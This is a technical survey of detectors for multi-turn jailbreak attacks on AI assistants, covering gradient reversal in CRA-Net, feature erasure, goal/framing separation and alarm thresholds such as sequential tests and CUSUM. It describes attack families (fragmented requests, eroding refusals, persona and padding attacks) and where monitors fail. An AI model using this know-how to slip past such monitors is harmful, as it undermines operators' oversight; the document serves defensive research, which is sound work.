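A session detector that uses gradient reversal has three parts. The *encoder* turns a session into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The attack classifier uses $\mathbf{h}$ to predict whether the session is adversarial. The nuisance classifier uses the same $\mathbf{h}$ to predict the nuisance feature, such as whether the session is long. Researchers often call these classifiers *heads*, because several can be attached to one encoder.

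Let $\theta_e$, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_n$ be the parameters of the encoder, the attack classifier and the nuisance classifier, and let $L_a$ and $L_n$ be the losses of the two classifiers. The objective is

$$E(\theta_e, \theta_a, \theta_n) = L_a(\theta_e, \theta_a) - \lambda\, L_n(\theta_e, \theta_n)$$

Training minimizes $E$ over the encoder and attack-classifier parameters and maximizes it over the nuisance-classifier parameters. Because $L_n$ has a minus sign, maximizing $E$ makes the nuisance classifier as accurate as possible. The encoder therefore has to support accurate attack predictions while preventing accurate nuisance predictions, even as the nuisance classifier improves. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second aim.

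The nuisance classifier has to stay good at its task, because a bad classifier could fail even if $\mathbf{h}$ still encoded the nuisance feature. Making it reliably wrong would not hide the feature, because the classifier could learn to reverse its predictions. Ideally, by the end of training, the nuisance classifier does no better than chance.

In pseudocode, each training step looks like this:

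```
for each batch of sessions:
    h = encoder(sessions)
    L_a = loss(attack_classifier(h), attack_labels)
    L_n = loss(nuisance_classifier(h), nuisance_labels)
    compute the gradients of L_a and L_n

    attack_classifier   -= rate * gradient of L_a
    nuisance_classifier -= rate * gradient of L_n
    encoder -= rate * (gradient of L_a - lambda * gradient of L_n)
```

Ganin and Lempitsky showed how to do this with standard software. They place a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the nuisance classifier. The layer leaves $\mathbf{h}$ unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. The software can then minimise both losses as usual, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient from the nuisance classifier.

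### One update by hand

Suppose the encoder has a single weight, $w = 0.5$, and computes $h = wx$. The current session has $x = 1$ and is both adversarial and long. The attack classifier computes $\sigma(h)$ and the nuisance classifier computes $\sigma(2h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

With $h = 0.5$, the attack classifier gives the session a 0.622 probability of being adversarial, and the nuisance classifier gives it a 0.731 probability of being long. The gradient of the attack loss with respect to $w$ is $0.622 - 1 = -0.378$. For the nuisance loss it is $2 \times (0.731 - 1) = -0.538$. Both are negative, so raising $w$ would make both classifiers more accurate on this session. The table shows one update with a learning rate of 0.1.

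| $\lambda$ | Combined gradient | New $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.378 | 0.538 |
| 0.05 | −0.351 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | −0.109 | 0.511 |
| 1 | +0.160 | 0.484 |

At a reversal strength of 0.05, reversal barely changes the update. Above about 0.70, the weight moves in the opposite direction, and the attack classifier gets worse on a session it should flag. The nuisance classifier's weight rises from 2 to about 2.013 in every case, because its gradient keeps the normal sign.

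An encoder with one weight can't help one classifier without helping the other, but an encoder with thousands of weights can shrink the parts of $\mathbf{h}$ that reveal only length and keep the parts that reveal only attacks. The conflict remains wherever the same part reveals both length and attacks.

Early in training, the nuisance classifier knows little and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1:

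$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The value reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

### The two reversed heads in CRA-Net

Mishra and colleagues use gradient reversal twice in CRA-Net, their recurrent network that scores a session from eight numbers per turn. One reversed head predicts length. The other predicts the attack family from the network's final state. Their loss is

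$$\mathcal{L}_{DA} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}} + \lambda_{\text{fam}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fam}}$$

with the gradients of the last two terms reversed before they enter the recurrent network. The defaults are $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\lambda_{\text{fam}} = 0.3$.

The position of $\lambda$ in this formula affects how fast the nuisance classifier learns. In Ganin and Lempitsky's first version, $\lambda$ sits in the reversal layer, so the classifier learns at full speed whatever the value of $\lambda$. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer paper on the same method, puts $\lambda$ on the loss and has the layer multiply the gradient by −1. Mishra and colleagues' formula follows the second form. With plain gradient descent and $\lambda = 0.05$, the length head therefore learns at a twentieth of the normal speed, which makes it a weak adversary. Optimisers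 that rescale each parameter's steps would undo much of this slowdown.

The length head's task is also odd on CRA-Bench, where every session has eight turns. Mishra and colleagues describe the task in two ways. In their description of the two-head model, the head predicts the session's total number of turns from the final state. The answer is always eight, so the head can learn to output a constant whatever the state, which sends no useful gradient to the encoder. In their earlier description, the head predicts the current turn number after each turn. That version can change the encoder, but it removes information about position within a session, not session length.

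The family head doesn't remove a shortcut to the label either. Half the sessions in every family are attacks and half are benign twins, so a detector can't predict the label from the family alone. Mishra and colleagues added the head because they suspected the encoder was learning a separate cue for each family, such as the rate at which one template's disclosures build up. They hoped that an encoder whose output didn't reveal the family would rely on signs common to all attacks.

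### Results on original and paraphrased sessions

CRA-Bench v0.2 is the paraphrased version of the benchmark described earlier. It has 675 template strings, including the originals. The generator draws from these at random and keeps everything else the same, including the number of sessions, the people and the topics. Distinct user messages rose from 1,197 to 3,359, and distinct replies from 464 to 2,847.

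Mishra and colleagues trained and tested each model separately on each version. The table shows the share of benign sessions flagged at a threshold that caught 90% of attacks in the validation data.

| Reversed heads | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | Benign flagged, original | Benign flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.931 | 45.0% | 24.2% |
| Length | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
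| Length and family | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |

Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain on the original sessions to the length head, and conclude that the family head produced a representation that paraphrasing doesn't disturb. They recommend the model with both heads.

The rise from 0.881 to 0.993 can't come from removing differences in session length, because there were none. It could come from hiding the turn number, from a general smoothing effect of the extra loss, or from a lucky training run. The published confidence intervals don't rule out a lucky run, because Mishra and colleagues computed them by resampling test sessions, not by retraining the network from different random starting points. With so little training data, the results could easily vary a lot between runs.

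On paraphrased text, the model without reversal ranks sessions best. It also beats the two-head model within every family (0.833 against 0.735 on fragmented requests, 1.000 against 0.996 on refusals, and 0.991 against 0.979 on fact collection). The two-head model flags fewer benign sessions (21 of 120, against 29 for the model without reversal), but the 95% confidence interval for the model without reversal runs from 0.8% to 61.4%.

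The identical scores of 0.919 are also less stable than they look. On fragmented requests, the two-head model's AUROC was 0.534 on the original sessions and 0.735 on the paraphrased ones. If paraphrasing left the representation unchanged, the score would not jump this much, and the two scores come from separately trained networks anyway.

Adding the family head to the length head raised AUROC on paraphrased text from 0.829 to 0.919. But the table has no result for the family head alone, so the family head may just be repairing damage from the length head.

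Tests on ordinary chats gave mixed results, which depend heavily on how the operator sets the threshold. With thresholds from the paraphrased benchmark, the length-head model flagged 20% of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and the two-head model flagged none. With thresholds from the original benchmark, Mishra and colleagues report the two-head model's rate as 0% in their text but 60% in a table. On a larger version of the benchmark with five families, the two-head model flagged every ShareGPT conversation in the sample, while the length head alone flagged 80%.

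### Attack families left out of training

A *leave-one-family-out test* trains a detector on all attack families except one and tests it on that one. This is a harder test of the family head than paraphrasing, because the detector has to recognise a new method of attack rather than a known method in new wording.

For this purpose, Mishra and colleagues added the two low-drift families described earlier, persona attacks and padding attacks (requests buried among harmless passages), which brought the paraphrased benchmark to 2,000 sessions. In the benign twins, the user asks the same persona for creative writing or sends only the harmless passages. When all five families were in the training data, the model without reversal again did well, with an AUROC of at least 0.942 in every family, while the length-head model's AUROC fell to 0.864 on persona attacks.

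The leave-one-out test also included *Deep CORAL*, which has no opposing classifier. It computes a covariance matrix for each family's final states, which records how much each hidden value varies and which values vary together. Training penalizes differences between the families' matrices, which pushes the families towards the same pattern of variation, though their averages may still differ.

Every model in the table has the length head, so even the version Mishra and colleagues call "vanilla", which adds nothing else, uses gradient reversal.

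| Training families | Added method | Fragments | Refusals | Fact collection | Persona | Padding | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.161 | 0.914 | 0.076 | – | – | 0.384 |
| 2 | family reversal | 0.167 | 0.477 | 0.133 | – | – | 0.259 |
| 2 | Deep CORAL | 0.169 | 0.936 | 0.048 | – | – | 0.385 |
| 4 | none | 0.339 | 1.000 | 0.418 | 0.745 | 0.636 | 0.628 |
| 4 | family reversal | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.511 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.647 |
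| 4 | Deep CORAL | 0.462 | 0.927 | 0.340 | 0.984 | 0.461 | 0.635 |

With two training families, family reversal did much worse than training without it. With four, the three methods' mean scores are within 0.02 of each other, although their scores on a single family differ by up to 0.30. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear which method is best.

Training on more families helped more than either alignment method did, although comparing the means overstates the gain because they cover different families. On just the three original families, the length-head model rose from 0.384 to 0.586. The models trained on four families also had twice as many training sessions. Mishra and colleagues report in their text that family reversal improved from 0.387 to 0.647, but their table gives 0.259 as the starting point. They also reduced $\lambda_{\text{fam}}$ from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two tests,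 so the gain for family reversal has at least two causes.

Fragmented requests stayed below 0.5 in all six rows, so the detectors ranked most of these attacks below their benign twins. A likely reason is that fragmented requests drift more than their twins, while fact-collecting sessions drift less. A detector that learns from fact collection that low drift is suspicious will therefore misrank fragmented requests, and one that learns the opposite from fragmented requests will misrank fact collection when that family is left out. Attempts to wear down refusals are easier to detect because falling refusals are a sign of an attack whichever families the detector trained on.

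Gradient reversal had little chance of fixing this. Ganin and Lempitsky included unlabelled examples of the new kind of image in training, so their network could align them with the old kind. CRA-Net was trained without any examples from the held-out family, so its family head could only make the training families look alike, with no guarantee that a new family would look like them too.

### How strongly to reverse the gradient

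The choice of $\lambda_{\text{fam}}$ mattered more than the choice of method. With four training families, the mean AUROC was 0.647 at $\lambda_{\text{fam}} = 0.1$ and 0.465 at $\lambda_{\text{fam}} = 0.3$. That difference of 0.18 is about ten times the gap between the best and worst methods in the lower half of the table.

If the weight on the reversed gradient is too low, the nuisance head has little effect on the encoder. If it is too high, the reversed gradient outweighs the attack gradient, as in the last row of the worked example, and the encoder loses evidence of attacks. The right weight depends on the sizes of both gradients, which change with the data, the number of families and the stage of training, so a weight chosen on one benchmark is a poor guide for another.

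Mishra and colleagues suggest that two training families give the adversarial method too little variety to learn what all attacks have in common. That may be part of the explanation, but Deep CORAL used the same two families and did no harm. The reversal strength of 0.5 is at least as likely a cause. Mishra and colleagues recommend Deep CORAL when adversarial training is unstable.

They also compare reversal strengths by their scores on the held-out families. If they chose 0.1 because it scored best there, 0.647 overstates how well the method would do on an unseen family. A fair test needs one held-out family for choosing the strength and another for the final score.

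### What a fresh classifier can recover

Ganin and Lempitsky judged their method partly by the nuisance classifier's error, since adaptation usually worked better when that error was high. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that this error can be misleading.

"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data" trained networks on tweets to predict either the writer's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. A second head, with its gradient reversed before reaching the encoder, predicted the writer's race (using labels inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. Each group made up half of the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the reversed head, to predict the same attribute.

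| Main task | Attribute | Recovered without reversal | Recovered after reversal | Main-task accuracy, without and with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the first row, the reversed head's accuracy of 49.0% at the end of training made the method look more successful than it was. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had seen. The reversed head had been training against an encoder that kept changing, and the encoder only had to defeat that one head in its current state. A new classifier trained on a fixed encoder can find information that the reversed head missed.

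Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the reversed head. Larger heads made some attributes harder to recover but others easier. With $\lambda$ at 5, accuracy on the sentiment task fell to chance. Using five heads cut the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train. The words that revealed authors' attributes tended to be rare, so they would have received few updates during training.

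Reversal still reduced what the new classifier could recover in all four rows, so the method has some use. A detector also differs from a system that must keep an attribute secret, because its representation can contain the turn count without the attack classifier using it. The new classifier shows that the information is available, but a separate test is needed to show whether it affects the score. Mishra and colleagues report neither test for CRA-Net, so it isn't clear how much their encoder still reveals about the attack family.

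### When the nuisance feature predicts the label

Removing a feature limits a detector's accuracy if the feature is genuinely correlated with attacks. In the earlier example, 20% of short sessions and 80% of long ones are attacks, with equal numbers of each length. If the representation contains no information about length, a detector must flag the same share $r$ of both groups. Its error rate is then at least $|r - 0.2|$ on short sessions and at least $|r - 0.8|$ on long ones. These sum to at least 0.6 for any $r$, so the average error is at least 30%. Simply flagging every long session and no short ones gives an error of 20%.

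*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proved a general limit of this kind for methods that make two groups look alike. It also showed that equal attack rates don't guarantee success. In its example, the first group has values between −1 and 0, with positive cases above −0.5, and the second has values between 1 and 2, with positive cases below 1.5. A rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is always right for both groups.

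Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the first group and subtracts 1 from the second. Both groups then run evenly from 0 to 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the positive cases are in the upper half for one group and the lower half for the other. Any rule that classifies a value correctly in one group therefore misclassifies it in the other, and the two error rates always sum to 100%. Drift in fragmented requests and fact-collecting sessions has the same structure. Labels from both families would steer the encoder away from such an alignment, but a new family has no labels.

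CoSafe is the extreme case because its turn counts and labels correspond exactly. If the length head had removed all information about length, CRA-Net could only have guessed the labels. It still had an AUROC of 1.000, so its score perfectly revealed the length of every session.

In the earlier comparison of CoSafe attacks with ShareGPT chats of equal length, CRA-Net without reversal had an AUROC of 1.000 but flagged every ShareGPT chat at its threshold. Adding the length head cut the false alarm rate to 45.5%, with an AUROC of 0.992. This result is the best evidence that the head can help where training lengths differ, although both models appear to have been trained on the attacks used to test them.

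*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) responds to Zhao and colleagues' limit by matching the groups within each class. For length, this means making long attacks resemble short attacks, and long benign sessions resemble short benign ones. The representation can still reflect the higher attack rate among long sessions, so a perfect detector remains possible. Gradient reversal can do this with separate nuisance heads for attacks and benign sessions. Balanced batches achieve something similar by equalising the attack rates of long and short sessions before training.

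### Erasing a feature with linear algebra

Instead of training an encoder to hide a feature, a researcher can remove the feature from a finished encoder's output. *Null It Out* (2020) describes *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, finds the direction $\mathbf{w}$ that the classifier uses, and removes that component from every representation:

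$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}$$

If $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 2, and subtracting $2\mathbf{w}$ from $\mathbf{h}$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\mathbf{w}$. Other directions may still partly reveal the feature, so INLP trains another classifier and repeats the step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection based on group averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the representation less.

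*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that leaves no covariance between the representation and the feature. If the feature's value $z$ is available for each session, the formula subtracts whatever a linear regression on $z$ would predict:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \Sigma_{hz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

Here $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between the representation and the feature, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the feature's variance. Suppose a hidden value rises by 0.3 on average for each extra turn, and the average session has eight turns. For a session with twelve turns, the method then subtracts 1.2 from that value. This version suits turn counts, which an operator always knows. The standard version of LEACE needs labels only when the researcher fits it, so it could remove signs of dialect without the operator having to record each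 user's dialect.

Linear erasure needs no opposing network, which can make training unstable, and has no $\lambda$ to tune, but its guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose a hidden value is always 0 in long sessions, while in short ones it is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. Both groups average 0, so the value's covariance with length is zero. A classifier that checks whether the value is exactly 0 still identifies every long session. Even the raw value ranks long sessions above short ones in two out of three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns of both problems and therefore tests erasure with nonlinear classifiers. It also considers erasure within each class of the main task, which is similar to the class-by-class matching described above.

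Other methods lie between INLP and gradient reversal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares several of them. RLACE trains two components against each other, as gradient reversal does, but restricts both to linear operations. SPLINCE also requires erasure to preserve the covariance with the main label. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses gradients from a nonlinear classifier to choose each projection, which can remove signs of the nuisance feature that INLP would miss.

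CRA-Net would be a good candidate for LEACE, because a single linear layer turns its final state into a score. If the state has no covariance with turn count, neither does the layer's output before the logistic function. The ranking could still depend on length, as in the example. Mishra and colleagues compared reversal only with Deep CORAL, so we don't know how erasure would perform on their data.

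### Separating goal from framing

A feature that is a nuisance in one setting can be evidence in another. A novelist may present a request as fiction for innocent reasons, while an attacker may do so to hide a harmful goal. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a combination of a *goal*, what the user wants done, and a *framing*, how the user presents it. It keeps information about both and stores the two separately.

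One explanation of jailbreaks uses a simple model of the assistant's decision. Each task has benefits and penalties, and the framing sets their weights. Suppose a task scores +2 for helpfulness and −3 for harm, and the assistant complies if the weighted total is above 0. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is −1.0, so it refuses. If a new framing shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total is +0.5, so it complies, although the goal hasn't changed.

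To separate the two factors, Farzam and colleagues built a collection of prompts in which some pairs share a goal but differ in framing, and others share a framing but differ in goal. A small network takes the activations of an unmodified language model and produces two vectors, one for each factor. Its loss has three parts:

- A contrastive term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and pushes apart those of prompts with different goals. It does the same for framing.
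- An orthogonality term penalises the squared dot product of a prompt's goal and framing vectors, which discourages the two from pointing along the same line.
- A reconstruction term penalises the network if the original activations can't be rebuilt from the two vectors together.

The detector, FrameShield, then looks for unusual framing vectors. Farzam and colleagues report that the method improved detection across several families of language models. They designed it for single prompts. A version for sessions would also have to represent how the framing changes from turn to turn.

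They deliberately avoid driving the orthogonality term to zero. Some goals fit only some framings, so the two are always linked in a coherent prompt, and separating them completely could remove signs that a safety check needs. The same argument applies to gradient reversal, because a nuisance feature may be suspicious only in combination with something else.

Their measure can miss leakage, however, because two vectors can be at right angles and still determine each other, for example if the goal vector is $(s, 0)$ and the framing vector is $(0, s)$ for the same number $s$. A low orthogonality penalty therefore doesn't show that the framing is absent from the goal vector. As with gradient reversal, testing for that requires a newly trained classifier.

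### Checks for anyone using gradient reversal

1. Confirm that the nuisance feature varies in the training data, and measure the attack rate at each of its values. A reversed length head has little to remove if every session is equally long, and it can't work properly if length and label always coincide.
2. Train versions with no reversed heads, with each head alone and with all of them, using the same data and at least five random starting points for each. If the differences between versions are no larger than those between starting points, leave the heads out.
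3. Freeze the encoder and train new classifiers to predict the nuisance feature from it. Include a linear and a nonlinear one, and test them on sessions that the encoder has never seen. Run the same test on the model without reversal, so that there is something to compare the result with.
4. Change the nuisance feature directly and see whether the score moves. For length, this could mean adding harmless turns to benign sessions. For dialect, it could mean having fluent speakers rewrite the same conversation.
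5. Choose $\lambda$ on one left-out attack family and report results on another. Publish the results for every value tried, since a method that works only in a narrow range may fail when the traffic changes.
6. Report AUROC and false alarms for each attack family, dialect and range of lengths. CRA-Net's steady 0.919 concealed a change of 0.20 on fragmented requests.

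## Setting the alarm and responding to it

A detector that ranks sessions well still needs a threshold, which determines how many innocent users it flags. Because attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and one in a thousand is adversarial. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign sessions raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to 999 and raises the share of correct alarms to 47%.

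In general, if $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are adversarial, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}$$

The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

| Adversarial sessions | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
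| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Many benchmarks resemble the top row, because half their sessions are attacks. Nobody has published reliable attack rates for real services. Lee guesses that between 0.01% and 5% of requests are malicious on a service that checks payment and identity. In Lee's simulation, where 3.2% of sessions were adversarial, 77% of the detector's alarms were correct at a 1% false-positive rate. If one session in a thousand were adversarial, only 9% of alarms would be correct at the same false-positive rate.

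These rates also determine how many reviewers a service needs. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the 10,890 alarms in the example would require about 113 reviewers working eight-hour days. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about 20.

### Scoring after every turn

A detector that scores the conversation after each turn has many chances to raise a false alarm, so its false-positive rate for a session is higher than its rate for a single turn. As with the single-message filter that flagged 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, a 1% false-positive rate per turn grows to 8% over eight turns and 26% over thirty if the errors are independent. Real errors are rarely independent, because the text scored at turn 9 is mostly the same as at turn 8, so the session rate is usually lower than this calculation gives.

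Mishra and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing the threshold from each session's highest score, which treats the whole session as one test. But the resulting rate holds only for sessions as long as those in the calibration data, and an operator doesn't know in advance how long a conversation will last.

A *sequential test* limits the total chance of a false alarm however many times the detector checks. *E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, applies this idea to agents, using the scores that a verifier gives after each step to distinguish failing runs from successful ones. Applied to conversations, the test would compare how probable the scores so far are in adversarial and benign sessions:

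$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{adversarial}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{p_{\text{benign}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

The alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share of benign sessions that ever raise an alarm. For a limit of 1%, the threshold is 100.

In a benign session, $M_t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, because otherwise their average result would exceed the dollar they started with. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) cites Ville's inequality, the general form of this result.

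Suppose a filter flags 30% of turns in attacks and 10% in benign sessions, independently from turn to turn. A flagged turn multiplies $M_t$ by 3, and an unflagged turn multiplies it by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. Four flagged turns in a row raise $M_t$ from 1 to 81, and a fifth raises it to 243 and triggers the alarm. The test controls false alarms even with a filter this weak, but detection is slow. Most turns in these attacks go unflagged, so the alarm takes more than 30 turns on average. With a better filter, which flags 60% of turns in attacks and 5% in benign sessions, it takes about five.

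The guarantee depends on knowing the two probability distributions, which an operator must estimate from past sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also describes a less cautious threshold, chosen from a calibration sample, that catches more but limits false alarms only with high probability over the choice of sample. Neither guarantee holds if users start behaving differently from those in the sample.

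*E-valuator* points out that making scores accurate as probabilities isn't enough either. If a score of 0.9 is accurate, 90% of the sessions with that score are attacks, but we still don't know what share of benign sessions will reach 0.9 at some point in thirty turns.

Even when the false alarm rate per session stays within its limit, frequent users can have a high chance of being wrongly flagged. Someone who has 100 harmless conversations in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one. At 0.1% per session, the chance is about 10%.

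### Two ways to choose the threshold

Mishra and colleagues compared two ways of setting the threshold on their benchmark with five attack families. They first chose the threshold that caught 90% of attacks in the validation data. They then chose one that flagged at most 1% of 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats and counted the attacks it caught. The table shows the results for CRA-Net with one reversed head (length) and with two (length and attack family).

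| Reversed heads | Basis for the threshold | Threshold | ShareGPT chats flagged | Test attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90% detection | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| Length and family | 90% detection | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| Length | at most 1% of chats flagged | 0.774 | at most 1% | 64% |
| Length and family | at most 1% of chats flagged | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

It makes sense to start from false alarms, because an operator has plenty of ordinary traffic and few labelled attacks. Mishra and colleagues recommend the last row for live use, but its figures are inconsistent with the other rows. Detection rises from 90% to 100% as the threshold rises from 0.476 to 0.492, but raising a threshold can never catch more attacks.

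The two rows may come from different training runs. The 90% could also be the target from the validation data rather than a measurement on the test data, but this seems unlikely, because if 10% of attacks score below 0.476, the chance that none of the 200 test attacks does is less than one in a billion.

The zero false alarms are also weaker evidence than they appear. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold just above the highest score among the chats, about 0.49, so none of those 1,000 chats could raise an alarm. Even in a fresh sample, zero alarms in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. At that rate, the service with a million sessions a day would have about 3,000 false alarms a day for 1,000 attacks.

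If both rows describe the same model and chats, every chat's highest score lies between 0.476 and 0.492, so a small change in the model or its inputs could move all of these scores across the threshold.

Other false-alarm figures in the paper are hard to interpret. Of the two conflicting rates mentioned earlier for the two-head model, 0% and 60%, the paper probably intended 60%, because a note under the table explains why the rate is so high. The text and the table also give different rates for the length-head model at the original benchmark's threshold (11.6% and 0%). Apart from that 11.6%, the exact rates reported for these two models on ShareGPT are 0%, 20%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Five chats would always produce multiples of 20%, but 1,000 chats would be unlikely to produce only those by chance. The same pattern might appear if the chats' scores fell into a few tight clusters, so the individual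 scores are worth checking.

The ShareGPT sample is also cleaner than real traffic. Mishra and colleagues removed conversations with known unsafe keywords and kept only those with 2 to 16 user turns. This filtering probably removed many conversations from the novelists, nurses and security researchers whom a detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

A threshold can miss attacks as well as flag harmless chats. Mishra and colleagues tested the length-head model on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats of equal length. The model generally ranked attacks above chats (AUROC 0.919), but the threshold carried over from the artificial benchmark caught only 20.7% of the attacks while flagging 1.8% of the chats. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have flagged 16.2% of the chats.

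The remedy is to calibrate on realistic traffic, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* argues, and then measure the false-positive rate on a large sample of harmless sessions not used for calibration. At a true rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 such sessions would produce only about ten false alarms, and ten alarms are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Recent traffic will contain some unlabelled attacks, which tend to push the threshold up. If one session in a thousand is an attack and the operator flags the top 0.1% of sessions, a perfect detector would flag only attacks. The operator can estimate how far a real detector falls short by having people review a sample. The operator has to repeat the measurement whenever the assistant, the policy or the user population changes.

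### How early an alarm comes

*Time to detection* is the number of turns between the start of an attack and the alarm. It matters because an alarm raised after the assistant has given forbidden help can only limit further damage. However, the start of a gradual attack is often a matter of opinion.

Mishra and colleagues report a different measure under this name. Their figures count the turns remaining in the session when the alarm goes off, so a larger number is better. On the original benchmark, the length-head model averages 1.83 turns and the two-head model 3.65, which in an eight-turn session correspond to alarms at about turn 6 and turn 4. Confusingly, their definition instead describes the turns remaining before the *start* of the attack.

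The two-head model raises alarms earlier, but it also has a much higher false-positive rate on the benign twins. Some of its alarms may come before the attack begins, because one setting of the benchmark's template for fragmented requests makes the first four of eight turns harmless. An alarm during those turns appears in the results as a very early detection, although the session contains no evidence of an attack yet.

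Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, count backwards from the harm instead. They define the *compliance point* as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers label harmful. The *detection lead* is the number of turns between the alarm and that reply:

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{compliance}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

A positive lead means that the operator could have stopped the harmful reply. The average lead can hide failures, so an operator also needs to know the share of attacks caught in time. For example, a detector that catches one attack four turns early and three attacks one turn late has an average lead of +0.25 turns, but it caught only one of the four attacks in time to stop it.

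SafeDream computes a risk score $r_t$ at each turn from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B. It then adds up the evidence with *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. It converts each risk score to log-odds, $\Lambda_t = \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$, and updates a running total:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. An alarm goes off when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $A$. Suppose $\kappa$ is −2 and $A$ is 4. Risk scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have log-odds of about −0.85, −0.41 and 0, so $G_t$ rises to 1.15, 2.75 and then 4.75. The alarm goes off at the third turn, although no turn looks more likely than not to be harmful.

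Because the CUSUM total can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening doesn't protect an attacker. In the earlier sequential test, ten unflagged turns would reduce $M_t$ to 0.08, and the alarm would then take seven flagged turns in a row to trigger instead of five. CUSUM would start from zero with or without those ten turns. However, it lacks the sequential test's limit on false alarms, which holds however long the conversation runs.

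Yan and colleagues make this weakness worse by setting $\kappa$ to the average log-odds in benign conversations. They expect this to keep the total near zero in those conversations, but because the total can't fall below zero, random variation slowly pushes it up. If the log-odds vary independently from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 1, the total averages about 3.4 after 25 turns, close to the threshold of 4 in the example. Setting $\kappa$ somewhat above the benign average would prevent this. The conversations in their main test average about five turns, too few to reveal the problem.

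When the total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns of the conversation. A small network predicts the assistant's safety state in eight simulations with messages drawn from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attack messages raise the predicted risk much more than the harmless ones do, SafeDream raises an early alarm. The table shows the results on the main test set when Yan and colleagues changed parts of the system.

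| Version | Attacks caught | Average lead | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.7% | 1.11 turns | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 1.49 turns | 13.8% |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 0.53 turns | 10.2% |
| Simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 1.01 turns | 25.6% |

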